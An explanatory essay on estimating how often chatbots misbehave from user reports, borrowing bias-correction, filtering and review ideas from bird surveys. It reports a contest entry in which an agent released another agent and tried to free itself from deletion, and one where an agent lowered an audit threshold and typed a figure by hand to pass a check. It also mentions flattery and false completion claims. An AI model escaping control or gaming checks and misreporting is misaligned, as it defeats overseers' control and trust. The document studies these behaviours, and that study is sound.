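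A checklist could recover some of that information by letting users answer the questions about behavior while withholding the text. Users who don't want to answer those questions either could record only that they withheld a session. Analysts could then count the missing sessions and calculate how much the rate would change if the fault had occurred in all of them or in none.

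## Differences between observers

In introducing a summary of research by Alison Johnston, eBird's staff wrote that ten birders who walk separately around the same park for an hour come back with ten different lists. The staff regard such differences between observers as the largest source of variability in the project's data. An analyst who ignores them may conclude that a park has many species when its lists are long because many experts visit it.

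### Estimating a birder's skill

eBird doesn't require people to pass a test to join, so analysts have to infer their skill from the lists they submit. Kelling, Johnston and colleagues (2015), in *Can Observation Skills of Citizen Scientists Be Estimated Using Species Accumulation Curves?*, did this with a type of graph ecologists have long used, which plots the number of species recorded against the time spent searching. The curve rises quickly at first, then flattens as fewer species remain to be found. It should rise faster for a skilled birder.

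Kelling and colleagues used about 826,000 complete checklists from 2004 to 2012, from six regions of the United States. In simplified form, their model was:

log *N* = *a* + *bh* + *c*√*h* + *X* + *u* + *vh* + *λ* log *n*

*N* is the expected number of species on a list, *h* is the number of hours, and *X* is everything else that affects *N*, such as season, habitat, time of day, distance and party size. The terms *u* and *v* vary by birder: *u* moves the whole curve up or down, and *v* changes how steeply it rises. The last term accounts for practice, with *n* equal to 1 for a birder's first checklist, 2 for the second and so on.

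A birder's skill score is the number of species the model predicts they would record on a standard outing, which lasts one hour from 7 am on 1 September and covers 1 km of average habitat. Using the same outing for everyone makes it possible to compare people who bird in different places and seasons.

Birders who scored in the top quarter reported nearly every species more often than those in the bottom quarter, as expected, because the score is based on how many species they report. The size of the gap for each species is more informative. The two groups reported Wild Turkeys, Great Blue Herons and Blue Jays at similar rates because these birds are easy to see and recognize. The largest gaps were for gulls, which are hard to tell apart, and for flycatchers and marsh birds, which people often find by ear. Known experts, such as regional reviewers and people who had written identification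 articles, always scored in the top quarter.

A birder who reports species that were not there also gets a higher score, and Kelling and colleagues leave such errors to eBird's review process. Shorebirds were among the species with large gaps, partly because good birders seek out the places where they gather. The score therefore partly reflects knowledge of where to find birds, as well as the ability to identify them.

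An analyst adds the score to a distribution model alongside effort, so that the model can predict what birders of equal skill would find in each place. Kelling and colleagues built models for 20 species in each region, ten easy to detect and ten hard, and used held-back checklists to test each model with and without the score. Adding the score improved 93 percent of the 120 models on one measure of accuracy and 88 percent on another. Where it made a model worse, the loss was small.

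However, the held-back lists were a tenth of the same collection, so the test shows that the score helps predict what eBird users will report. The map of where the birds are may not improve as much. Johnston, Fink and colleagues (2017), in *Estimates of observer expertise improve species distributions from citizen science data*, tested the score further in one of the six regions, around the western Great Lakes. They found that more expert birders recorded most species at a higher rate, and that accounting for expertise improved the estimated distributions.

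### How better observers create false trends

Differences in skill cause more trouble when skill changes over time. In the eBird study, people reported more species as they submitted more lists, and they improved fastest at the start. The model assumes that each tenfold increase in experience brings the same proportional gain. Kelling and colleagues chose this relationship because it fitted better than the others they tried.

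The North American Breeding Bird Survey, in which volunteers cover set routes once a year, has a longer record of the same problem. In *Observer Differences in the North American Breeding Bird Survey*, Sauer, Peterjohn and Link (1994) examined counts from 1966 to 1991 and found that only 367 of the 2,293 routes with more than five years of data had kept the same observer throughout.

Later observers on a route tended to record more species than earlier ones. Sauer and colleagues found that 66.7 percent of 409 species seemed to be increasing when they ignored this difference, but only 52.1 percent did when they gave each observer a separate baseline.

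They suggested two reasons for the improvement. When the survey began in 1966, it suddenly needed many people who could identify birds by song, so some of the first observers were weak. The coordinators also compared each newcomer's counts with those of earlier observers on the route. A newcomer who found far fewer birds was likely to be disqualified, while one who found more aroused little suspicion, so this check could have pushed the counts upward.

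Replacing observers can make a declining population appear to grow. Suppose ten routes have 100 thrushes each, and the number on each falls to 80 over ten years. The original observers detect 40 percent of the thrushes, but on seven routes they are replaced by observers who detect 60 percent. The total count rises from 400 to 432.

| | First year | Tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Thrushes present on each route | 100 | 80 |
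| Count on each of the three routes with the same observer | 40 | 32 |
| Count on each of the seven routes with a new observer | 40 | 48 |
| Total count on all ten routes | 400 | 432 |

The total count rises by 8 percent even though the number of thrushes has fallen by 20 percent. The three routes that kept the same observers show the true decline, which is why a separate baseline for each observer helps.

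But a separate baseline works only if each person's skill stays the same. If the three original observers had improved from detecting 40 percent of the thrushes to detecting 50 percent, they would have counted 40 in both years, and their counts would again have shown no decline.

Kendall, Peterjohn and Sauer (1996), in *First-Time Observer Effects in the North American Breeding Bird Survey*, looked for improvement after an observer's first year on a route. They removed each observer's first year on each route and recalculated the trends. The average trend became less favorable for 415 of 459 species, and the change averaged 1.8 percentage points a year. This suggests that observers count too few birds in their first year.

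Even an expert can have a poor first year on a route, because every new observer has to learn its stops and the survey's way of counting. Kendall and colleagues could not separate the effects of this learning from those of better identification. They had expected the first-year effect mainly in rare or difficult species, but also found it in several common ones.

They warned that a bias of this size could make a population look stable over 20 years when it had fallen by 40 percent. But compounding 1.8 percent a year gives a fall of about 30 percent, which is still large. The effect was much weaker in the survey's standard regional analysis, which gives less weight to routes with short or erratic records. Dropping the first years changed the median trend in that analysis by only 0.28 percentage points a year.

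### Chatbot users learn to get results

Chatbot users also become better observers. Someone who has been embarrassed by a citation the chatbot invented starts to check citations and finds more false ones. As with the thrushes, the number of reports rises even though the chatbot has not gotten worse.

Users also learn which prompts produce the behavior that interests them. Suppose a chatbot claims to be conscious in 1 percent of ordinary conversations, but in 20 percent of those that begin with a certain prompt about its hidden self. A forum's members hold 10,000 conversations a week. At first, 100 of these use the prompt, so there are about 99 claims from ordinary conversations and 20 from those with the prompt, or 119 in all. Six months later, 2,000 conversations use it, and there are about 80 claims from ordinary conversations and 400 from those with the prompt, or 480 in all.

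The weekly number of claims has quadrupled, although the model hasn't changed. Dividing claims by conversations doesn't solve this problem, because the number of conversations hasn't changed either. The share of conversations with a claim did rise from 1.2 to 4.8 percent, but the users caused the rise.

Learning can also reduce the number of reports. People who find that a chatbot gets dates wrong may start pasting in the source document, which makes the errors rarer without any change to the model. A company that released an update in the same month might get credit for the improvement.

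### Noticing a behavior and causing it

Chatbot users influence what they report more than birders do. A birder can play a recording of a song to draw a hidden bird into view, but the bird has to be there already. A chatbot's reply doesn't exist until the user writes something, and it depends partly on the user's wording, invented persona and persistence.

A user may therefore file many reports because they notice more or because the behavior occurs more often in their conversations. In this invented example, three people each hold 100 conversations, and someone else reads all 300 transcripts to see how often the behavior occurred.

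| User | Times it occurred | Times the user reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 12 |
| Ben | 12 | 3 |
| Carl | 3 | 3 |

Ben and Carl submit the same number of reports. Ben misses most instances of the behavior, while Carl rarely encounters it because of how he uses the chatbot. A skill score based on the number of reports would be the same for both.

It would also be wrong to adjust Ana's and Carl's figures to match, as an analyst might with two birders in the same park. Both figures are accurate, and the difference between them shows how the chatbot responds to different people. If Ana confides in the chatbot late at night and Carl asks it about spreadsheets, an average of their figures may describe neither kind of use.

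*Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest for examples of AI misbehavior that drew 295 entries in five weeks, nine of which won prizes. Contributors could do much to shape the result, because they supplied both the prompt and the self-contained software environment in which the organizers ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model. The organizers' criteria favored misbehavior that arose without contrived prompts, but also "viral potential".

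In one winning entry, the agent had to examine other AI agents and send the unsuitable ones for deletion, and its prompt included a warning that failure would be punished. One of the other agents, whose lines the contestant had scripted, blocked its own deletion and offered to help the examiner escape. After many failed attempts to delete it, the examiner released it and then tried to release itself. The entry shows that the agent could do this under that pressure, but it is poor evidence of how often an agent would do this in an ordinary job.

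Another winner was less theatrical. The agent had to audit a list of transactions and pass a check, with the added sentence "We need a successful validation to close out the quarter." The check failed because the audit had flagged too few anomalies. The agent lowered the threshold for a suspicious payment from 10,000 to 1,000, which raised the number of flagged transactions from two to five. A bug still made the report's total read zero, so the agent typed a 5 by hand, and the report passed.

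Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that contestants could refine their entries until they met the criteria, which is different from finding unprompted misbehavior in ordinary use. They did not test variations themselves, but they marked suggestive phrases in the winning prompts and published the entries. Anyone can therefore delete the sentence about closing out the quarter and see whether the agent still changes the threshold, which would not be possible with only a screenshot of the altered report.

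### Records that separate the two

The most useful record is the full prompt, with the earlier messages, the settings and any files the chatbot could read. A record of failed attempts also helps. *Agents of Chaos* describes two weeks in which 20 AI researchers worked with agents under benign and adversarial conditions. It includes some of the failed attempts, so a reader is less likely to assume that every attack worked.

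The report should also identify the first unprompted occurrence, meaning the first time the behavior appeared before the user had asked for it or hinted at it. Suppose a chatbot helping a user with a cover letter remarks that it feels tired. She asks about its feelings, and its next ten replies discuss them. Those replies are largely answers to her questions, so an analyst should count one unprompted occurrence instead of eleven.

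Another user should then try to repeat the behavior in a fresh session, with memory and custom instructions turned off, to remove the effect of the first user's stored notes and follow-up habits. The second user should try both the original wording and a plain version of the request. If the behavior appears in 8 of 20 sessions with the original wording and in none of 20 with the plain version, the wording almost certainly matters, because chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 300 times. If the behavior appears about equally often with both, the first user's phrasing is a less likely explanation.

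Some behavior may be too rare to reappear in 20 sessions, or may depend on weeks of conversation with one person, which nobody can reproduce in a fresh session.

### Testing contributors on known transcripts

An observer's ability to notice a chatbot's behavior is easier to measure than the observer's influence over it. A project could have several experts judge a set of transcripts, some with the behavior and some without, then ask each contributor which ones show it. Because everyone would read the same text, differences in prompting style could not affect the scores.

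Such a test gives two numbers for each contributor: *d*, the share of real cases they catch, and *f*, the share of clean transcripts they wrongly flag. An analyst can use them to correct the contributor's reports:

true share = (reported share − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Suppose a contributor catches 8 of 10 real cases, wrongly flags 1 of 10 clean ones, and reports the behavior in 24 percent of her own sessions. The corrected rate is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 20 percent.

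If she had reported it in 5 percent of her sessions, the formula would have given a negative rate, which is impossible. Ten clean transcripts are far too few to measure a small error rate, and even a small error rate matters a great deal when the behavior is rare. A project could get a much better estimate by pooling results across contributors. If 50 people each read 20 clean transcripts, the project would have 1,000 judgments, enough to tell an error rate of 1 percent from one of 5 percent.

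eBird's skill score is mainly a measure of missed birds, whereas this test would measure false alarms as well. It would also be more reliable than asking people how good they are. In an online picture quiz, self-described expert birders were more likely than more modest participants to mistake common British birds for rare ones, although people's ratings of their own skill did generally predict correct answers.

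People may read chatbot responses more carefully during a test than in ordinary use, so a test may overstate how much they usually notice. A project could reduce this problem by asking contributors to reread a few randomly chosen past sessions of their own, and by comparing their original reports with an independent reader's findings.

### Hiding the model's name

A user's expectations can also affect a report. Someone who has read that a company's chatbot tells lies may examine its replies more suspiciously than a rival's. The simplest remedy is to hide which model wrote each reply.

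Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has collected users' votes on chatbot replies on a large scale since 2023. A user types a prompt, receives replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of the contests between them.

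Both models answer the same prompt from the same person, so a difference in users' wording can't explain why one reply was better. In this respect the comparison is like the thrush routes where the observer stayed the same. The ratings still depend on who visits the site and what they ask. If most visitors want help with code, the ratings will mostly reflect how well the models help with code.

The main criticism of Arena concerns the companies it ranks. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2 million contests involving 243 models and found that some companies had tested many versions privately and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

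A company that privately tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best rating is selecting results, like a user who regenerates an answer forty times and posts the funniest one. Suppose the company tests 27 equally good versions and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average by luck alone, and a reader who sees only that rating won't know about the other 26.

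Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company. By its own calculation, testing 50 versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and this advantage would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived. An 11-point advantage means winning 51.6 percent of contests instead of 50. Arena said its critics had claimed a boost of more than 100 points, and that this figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation.

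Arena is right that luck matters less as the same model collects new votes. But private testing can also help a company find a version that really does appeal to Arena's voters without being better at much else, and new votes won't correct that. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one customers can use.

The two sides also disagreed about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that 61.4 percent of Arena's data went to companies with closed models, 29.7 percent to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 8.9 percent to fully open-source models. Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9 percent. Singh and colleagues' two figures for open models total 38.6 percent, so most of this disagreement is about which models to call open.

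Arena's data matter because companies can train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Arena answered that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. The experiment is still good evidence that training on Arena's kind of prompt improves a model's performance on similar prompts.

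Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those from private tests, and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena promised less, saying it would mark retired models clearly and, if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in.

Anonymous voting can also fail if people guess which model they are reading. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that an attacker could change the rankings with about a thousand votes if the site had no protection against bots and similar abuse. The attack was a simulation on an offline copy, so it doesn't show that anyone has manipulated the real site.

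Arena has since become a large business. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports that the free site has tens of millions of visitors a month. Arena also sells detailed evaluations to AI companies whose products it ranks, and annualized revenue from that service had reached $100 million by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (Constantin, 2026). Earning money from these companies is not evidence that the rankings are biased, but it strengthens the case for publishing every score.

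*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) raises the more basic objection that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find replies to typical questions, not how well models perform in long, consequential tasks. This is the more serious problem for reports about faults, because a voter may prefer a confident answer with a false citation to a cautious one with no citation, and so reward the fault.

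Arena has begun to rank models on specific faults. According to UA.News, its new alignment category covers unauthorized actions, false attributions and false claims to have completed a task. Several OpenAI models lead the preliminary ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5 is sixth. A ranking only compares models, so it doesn't show whether a fault occurs in one task in ten or one in ten thousand.

A reporting project could keep the model names hidden but ask each user whether a defined behavior appeared in each reply, instead of which reply was better. Suppose 200 people do this with models A and B, and the behavior appears in both replies for 20 people, only in A's for 30, only in B's for 10, and in neither for 140. The rates are 25 percent for A and 15 percent for B. Only the 40 people who saw the behavior in one reply but not the other help to tell the models apart. Chance alone would split them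 30 to 10, or more unevenly, about once in 450 times.

This works best for the first reply. After that, the user responds to what each model has written, so by the tenth turn A and B may be answering quite different questions.

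## Filters and expert review

Even skilled observers make mistakes, so eBird uses an automatic filter to flag unusual records. A volunteer reviewer then decides whether to accept each flagged record into the public data.

### One woodpecker in Vermont

Suppose a birder in Windsor County, Vermont, sees a woodpecker at her feeder. It has some red on its head, so she takes it for a Red-headed Woodpecker, which is rare in the state. The species isn't on the list that the eBird app shows for her area, so she searches for it and adds it. The app then prompts her for comments before she can submit.

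The Vermont Center for Ecostudies' *How eBird Vermont Checks Your Observations* describes the filter as a spreadsheet for a county or group of counties. The spreadsheet gives the highest count that reviewers expect on one checklist for each species and date, and a higher count triggers review. If the limit is zero all year, every report of the species needs review. A limit of zero in winter catches birds out of season, such as a Bicknell's Thrush that should be in the Caribbean. Higher limits catch surprising counts, such as more than nine Veeries on one checklist in the breeding season.

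The birder submits the list with the comment "Seen well", which eBird warns is not enough by itself. The record goes to the local reviewer, who emails her for details. The woodpecker won't appear on eBird's public maps until the reviewer accepts the record, although birders who receive rare-bird alerts may already have heard about it. In Vermont, the record automatically becomes "unconfirmed" if she doesn't reply within 14 days.

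The observer replies that the bird had a red crown and a barred back. That description fits a Red-bellied Woodpecker, a more common bird, so the reviewer marks the record unconfirmed. The reviewer can't edit the observer's list, but she can correct the entry herself. If she leaves it as it is, it stays in her personal lists and downloads but doesn't appear in the public data.

The rest of her checklist remains public. If she marked it as complete, an analyst who fills in zeros will count it as a non-detection of Red-headed Woodpecker, which is correct here. But if she had seen one and described it badly, the review would have turned a detection into a zero. A true record is also counted as a zero while it waits for review.

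The Vermont Center for Ecostudies gives an invented example of a correct sighting going unconfirmed. A birder sees an Eastern Wood-Pewee unusually early, in March, but writes only "I know what I saw!", and the reviewer reasonably declines to confirm it. In the opposite example, a reviewer accepts a recording of a starling imitating a pewee as a real pewee. The first observer can still add a photo or a better description and have the record confirmed later, but nobody has much reason to reopen the second record.

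Reviewers ask for more evidence for rarer birds. For an exceptionally rare species, they may require a diagnostic photograph or recording. They may accept less evidence from birders they know to be reliable, but eBird's handbook limits this to minor rarities and birds already known to be present. The Vermont Center for Ecostudies notes that people sometimes disagree about which birders deserve this leniency.

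### The people who set the filters

Volunteers with local knowledge set the filters and update them, in some regions every week. They may tighten the filters for events that attract beginners, many of whom misidentify woodpeckers. After each change, eBird runs the region's old records through the new filter, so a birder may get an email about a sighting from years ago.

*Improving Data Quality in eBird* (Kelling, 2018) reports that more than 1,300 reviewers had checked almost 23 million observations by March 2018. This took more than 190,000 hours, or about 30 seconds per record. The reviewers accepted 57 percent of the records they evaluated. Their network later grew to more than 2,000 volunteers. In 2017, eBird's filters flagged about 4.1 million observations, 4.6 percent of those submitted.

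eBird has recruited reviewers in three ways. The most effective, Kelling writes, was to let partner organizations in places such as Taiwan, Spain and India find their own. eBird also approached people who were already submitting many records from a region that needed a reviewer. Where it had no active participants, as in Kamchatka in the Russian Far East, staff searched birding mailing lists for someone suitable, which worked least often.

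Marie Hosch became a reviewer in northeast Florida about a month after she finished high school, when the local reviewer was moving away. In 10,000 Birds' *An Interview with Marie Hosch, an eBird Reviewer*, she says she gets anywhere from a handful of reports a week in summer to five or more a day in winter. Most take her seconds, but an unusual one may need a phone call with her co-reviewer. The work is unpaid, apart from a free subscription to an online bird encyclopedia. Some regions have only one or two reviewers, who may have full-time jobs and go on vacation.

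### Errors that look normal

A filter can catch only records that look unusual. If the Vermont birder had made the opposite mistake and reported a Red-headed Woodpecker as a Red-bellied, her record would have passed. About 85 million observations passed the filters in 2017. The share that were wrong is unknown, but if it were 1 percent, that would be 850,000 errors, about half as many as the 1.75 million records that reviewers rejected from that year.

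Reviewers may set a limit of zero for a regular species that people often misidentify, so that they review every report of it. Anyone who submitted at least 100 complete checklists in the previous year can also flag a misidentified photo or recording, but most records have neither.

iNaturalist takes a different approach. It labels an observation "Research Grade" only if it has a photo or recording and other users support the identification. At least two people have to identify the species, and more than two-thirds of those who offer an opinion must agree. The rule applies to a pigeon as well as to a rare warbler, so it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what is normal for the area. In iNaturalist's own tests, in which experts identified random samples again, about 95 percent of Research Grade observations were correct. An average like that can hide much higher error rates for difficult groups.

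Agreement is less reliable if people follow one another. Suppose the first identification is wrong 10 percent of the time. If a second person judges the photo independently and makes the same mistakes at the same rate, about 1 percent of the identifications they agree on will be wrong. If the second person instead copies the first answer half the time, about 6 percent will be wrong.

When many people rely on the same software, they can make the same mistakes. Merlin, another app from the Cornell Lab, analyzes recordings and suggests which birds are singing. According to Birding Wire, it can identify 2,066 species by sound and gained 9.6 million users in 2025, while eBird gained 140,000. Merlin's *Birding reaches new highs on Global Big Day 2026* (2026) reports that 2.1 million Merlin users took part in a single day of birding that May.

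Hosch says the most common mistake she sees is assuming that Merlin is always right. People report absurdly rare birds with the comment "confirmed by Merlin", and their own recordings usually show that the app was wrong. In comments below the interview, a British birder put its accuracy at 95 percent or better, while a birder who knew central Mexico complained that it suggested birds from farther north. These are impressions, and both could be right, because the app has more recordings to learn from in some regions than in others.

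Reviewers see Merlin's errors mainly when the app suggests something rare. If it misidentifies one common local bird as another and the user accepts the identification, the record passes the filter, and a hundred users could make the same error.

AI editing can also make photographs unreliable as evidence. ETV Bharat's *AI-Enhanced Bird Photos Pose Credibility Threat In Citizen Science Platforms* (2026) describes a warning in *Nature* about the problem. A photographer in central Brazil asked an AI tool to improve a picture of an epaulet oriole. The tool apparently added features of the red-winged blackbird, a North American species, and the record was submitted under that name. iNaturalist users have flagged only about 1,400 of more than 610 million images for AI involvement, but subtle changes are hard to notice. eBird warns that even the default settings of AI noise reduction are likely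 to add false detail, and it tags such photos as over-edited. Asking an AI to tidy up a chatbot transcript could damage the evidence in the same way, so a reporting project should ask for the original.

### An audit with invented birds

In 2017 Henry Streby of the University of Toledo and three anonymous colleagues tested eBird's review process by submitting reports of birds that nobody had seen. They posted their paper, *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, in August 2026 on EcoEvoRxiv, a site for papers that have not been peer reviewed. They conclude that eBird's database "almost entirely reflects eBird's predetermined expectations".

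The auditors created 196 fictitious birders, four in each state except Hawaii. Each submitted several ordinary checklists and then one that included a slightly unusual bird, such as a Fox Sparrow in Ohio a few days after the filter's usual cutoff. In all, the fictitious birders submitted 1,188 checklists with 19,491 invented observations, 195 of which tripped a filter. The form then required a comment, and the auditors chose one at random from four: "Saw Clearly", "Seen Clearly", "Clearly Observed" and "Saw Well". If a reviewer emailed, the auditors sent a standard reply with a short description of the bird.

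All 19,295 of the expected observations they analyzed entered the database. The unusual ones had mixed results.

| What happened to the unusual record | Number |
|---|---|
| Accepted without any questions | 27 |
| Still not public more than two and a half years later, with no questions | 66 |
| Left out of the results | 102 |
| Total | 195 |

The university's ethics board for human-subjects research barred the auditors from using data they had gathered after sending any email in the review process. The 102 missing records therefore appear to be the ones that reviewers asked about. The auditors had also wanted to know whether reviewers treated people differently by region, or by the sex and race that their names suggested, but the board prohibited them from reporting those results. Streby and colleagues argue that the study never needed the board's approval and cite outside experts who agreed.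 Their account of the dispute, in an earlier version of the paper, is that people at Cornell accused Streby of misconduct in 2019, which led to seven years of investigation, arbitration and appeals.

From the remaining 93 records, they calculated that eBird accepted 29 percent of slightly unusual observations and rejected 71 percent. But this sample excluded the cases in which reviewers asked questions, so it contained only records that reviewers either accepted at once or apparently did nothing about. The true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 14 percent, if reviewers eventually accepted none of the 102 missing records, to 66 percent, if they accepted all of them.

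The word "rejected" is also doubtful. Streby and colleagues say that 34 percent of their 195 unusual observations received no apparent scrutiny in the months after submission. That is 66 records, exactly the number they count as rejected, so most or all of those records had probably just sat in the queue. Leaving a third of the unusual records without visible attention for over two and a half years would be a failure, but it isn't evidence that reviewers disbelieved them.

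The auditors submitted only false observations, but they also apply their results to true ones, reasoning that a reviewer can't tell the difference. However, someone who really sees a Fox Sparrow can photograph it or describe what it was doing, and eBird specifically tells people not to write only "Seen well". The audit tested how reviewers handle poorly documented claims. To test how reviewers treat true reports, the auditors would have needed real sightings with the evidence that real observers supply.

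The result for expected birds confirms that nobody routinely checks plausible records. It can't show how many such records are wrong, partly because the auditors copied about three-quarters of the species on a genuine list made at the same place a few days earlier, so most of the birds in their invented records were probably there.

Alexander Lin-Moore made some of these points in a comment on *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*. He saw the exclusion of most of the fake unusual records as "a demonstration that the system works as intended and as advertised". That is too generous if the records were missing only because nobody had looked at them, and it ignores the 27 that reviewers accepted based on two words. His stronger objection was that the broader conclusions rest on four numbers, with no comparison between eBird and other data. Streby replied that he expected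 misinterpretation from people "deeply tied to eBird" and promised to tell the full story of the dispute, but he did not answer the objections to the analysis.

The paper's most worrying argument is that filters and review could make a bird seem to reach a new area later than it did. Suppose a species reaches a county where its limit is zero, and reviewers leave most of the early reports unconfirmed. If they raise the limit five years later, new reports will enter the database automatically, and an analyst could date the bird's arrival five years too late. This could happen, especially in regions with few reviewers, but Streby and colleagues offer no measured example.

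They also claim that the older records would be permanently lost because eBird typically removes rejected observations from the observer's account. eBird and the Vermont Center for Ecostudies both say the records stay in the account. If so, reviewers could reconsider them, though someone would have to do the work.

An eBird filter sets an upper limit on what passes without review. A filter that allows ten Wood Thrushes on a May checklist doesn't determine whether thrushes appear on 2 percent of checklists or 30 percent, so the claim that eBird's maps would look much the same if people submitted random observations goes too far. The audit therefore gives more reason to distrust the edges of a species' range and its earliest and latest dates than the differences within those limits. The 2025 study of 495 declining and increasing species depended mostly on those differences.

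UC Davis' *Can Citizen Science be Trusted?* reports that data from iNaturalist and eBird capture the known seasonal patterns of birds in Northern California and Nevada. iNaturalist's observations don't pass through eBird's filters, so the filters can't fully explain this result. However, a database that reproduces well-known seasonal patterns can still be slow to show a change.

### A filter for chatbots

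eBird can treat surprise as a sign of possible error because most birds' ranges change slowly. Last May's thrushes are a good guide to next May's. A chatbot may behave differently the day after an update, without any announcement. A filter based on ChatGPT's behavior in March 2025 would have flagged the first reports of extreme flattery in April, and a reviewer who relied on experience from March might have rejected them.

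Nobody has even last month's rate for most chatbot behaviors. To measure a fault that occurs in 2 percent of sessions to within one percentage point either way, a project would need about 750 randomly chosen sessions with the same version. At 20 sessions a day, that would take more than five weeks. The flattering version of GPT-4o lasted about a week, long enough for only 140 sessions at that rate.

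Some checks don't need a baseline. eBird automatically hides any checklist longer than 50 miles, or 100 miles on the high seas, whatever birds it contains. A chatbot project could flag a session dated before the model's release, or a fault reported at turn 12 of a nine-turn conversation. It could also check whether many new accounts are sending reports from the same few internet addresses. Streby and colleagues submitted all their lists from a few addresses, and apparently nobody at eBird noticed.

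A filter could also select reports by what the chatbot did. For example, it could send a reviewer every report that an agent deleted files, spent money or sent a message without permission, even if such reports became common. This works best if the filter lists specific actions rather than a category like "serious harm", because people disagree about what is serious.

Flagged reports should also stay visible in the totals. Suppose 1,000 checklists for a new version include 30 reports that the chatbot claimed to have done something it hadn't. Reviewers have accepted 10, rejected 5 and not yet looked at 15. If those decisions are right, the true rate is between 1.0 and 2.5 percent. If the database hides the 15 unreviewed reports, readers will see 1.0 percent and won't know it is a minimum.

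Each decision should include its date and the version of the filter in force. Streby and colleagues report, citing Kelling, that about 10 percent of eBird's historical data change every year as people edit old lists and reviewers reach new decisions. A chatbot project that kept its earlier decisions could recalculate a rate under the old rules and check whether an apparent rise came from a change in the chatbot's behavior or in the reviewers' decisions.

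Plausible false reports would still pass the filters. Many people have seen chatbots invent citations, so a made-up report of an invented citation would look normal. But if users keep their transcripts, the project could request them for a random sample of the reports that no filter flagged. If 8 of 100 sampled reports turned out to be wrong, the error rate among all automatically accepted reports would be about 8 percent, and probably between 4 and 15 percent.

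### Who counts as an expert

A bird reviewer mainly has to know the local birds, but reviewing a chatbot report means answering several different questions, and the person best suited to answer one may be poorly suited to answer another.

| Question | Who can best answer it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot produce this text? | The developer, from its logs | The developer may prefer a particular answer |
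| Does the text fit the definition of the behavior? | Trained readers, including other users | They may all misread the definition in the same way |
| Is the advice wrong? | Someone who knows the subject, such as a doctor or tax adviser | Experts are scarce and expensive |
| What caused the reply? | The developer, or a tester who can repeat it | Outside testers can't see all the settings |

Heavy users would be good at some of this review, such as telling a coding agent's normal logs from strange ones. But their knowledge goes out of date when the model changes, and familiarity can lead them to dismiss a new behavior too quickly, just as a birder who knows that pewees arrive in May might dismiss a real one in March.

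The developer is often the best-informed reviewer, since it can look up settings that users can't see. But it has a stake in the answer, as the dealer in the Hastings case did. Without lying, it could ask for unusually strong evidence or delay embarrassing reports while it deals with the easy ones. A rate calculated from accepted reports would then be too low.

An independent reviewer should decide whether to accept a report, but should first ask the developer factual questions, because the developer has information that nobody else has. The developer could state which version of the chatbot produced the response, whether the transcript matches its log and whether a stored instruction was present. The reviewer would then publish the reason for accepting or rejecting the report. If the developer declined to answer, the reviewer would record that. Users would have to consent before anyone opened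 their logs, and the reviewer would still have to trust what the developer found in them.

Any project could also test its reviewers by mixing known cases into the queue, with the reviewers' advance consent. Half would be real transcripts and half altered ones, with equally good documentation. If reviewers accepted 45 of 50 real cases and 5 of 50 altered ones, their decisions would help a lot in telling the two apart. If they accepted 45 of each, the review would delay reports without helping to distinguish them. The eBird audit couldn't make this comparison because it had no real cases.

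### Systems that already take reports

In July 2026, three researchers announced FLARE-AI, a free online system for reporting flaws in AI models. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that many flaws affect several companies' models, but a report usually reaches only one company. Filling in the forms to warn a dozen organizations may take a day or more.

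The team surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that they collected different information and used incompatible categories, so their reports would be hard to combine. It developed its own system, FLARE-AI, with 49 experts from 32 organizations. FLARE-AI requires only six fields but can offer more, up to 30 in all, depending on the answers. It then produces a file that other software can read and suggests which developers, security bodies and incident databases should receive it.

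Six required fields are few enough for an ordinary user to complete, and the longer form suits a security researcher who has already done the testing. But FLARE-AI collects only reports of problems, so its reports can't be used to calculate how often problems occur.

FLARE-AI also leaves review to the recipients. The same report could go to a developer that dismisses it and a database that publishes it. That may be an advantage, because a copy outside the company makes a report harder to suppress. Zhu and colleagues consulted companies including Anthropic and Google about the design, which should make the reports more useful to those companies but doesn't settle who decides whether a report is true. At the July launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organizations.

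Human editors review submissions to the AI Incident Database, one of the groups that FLARE-AI's designers consulted. People submit news articles and other published accounts, and an editor decides whether each describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. Editors usually work from the published account and can't inspect the system involved. An accepted account fits the database's definition of an incident, but the underlying claim may still be mistaken.

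The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort these incidents by type and severity. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of how well the models do this. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on 10 incidents and classified each incident in five ways, using only what was in the reports. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final classifications.

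Before that discussion, their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31 on quadratic weighted kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement was higher, at 0.56, when they assigned each incident to a risk level under the European Union's AI Act. If two informed people disagree this much after reading the same report, a count of "severe" incidents depends heavily on who rates them.

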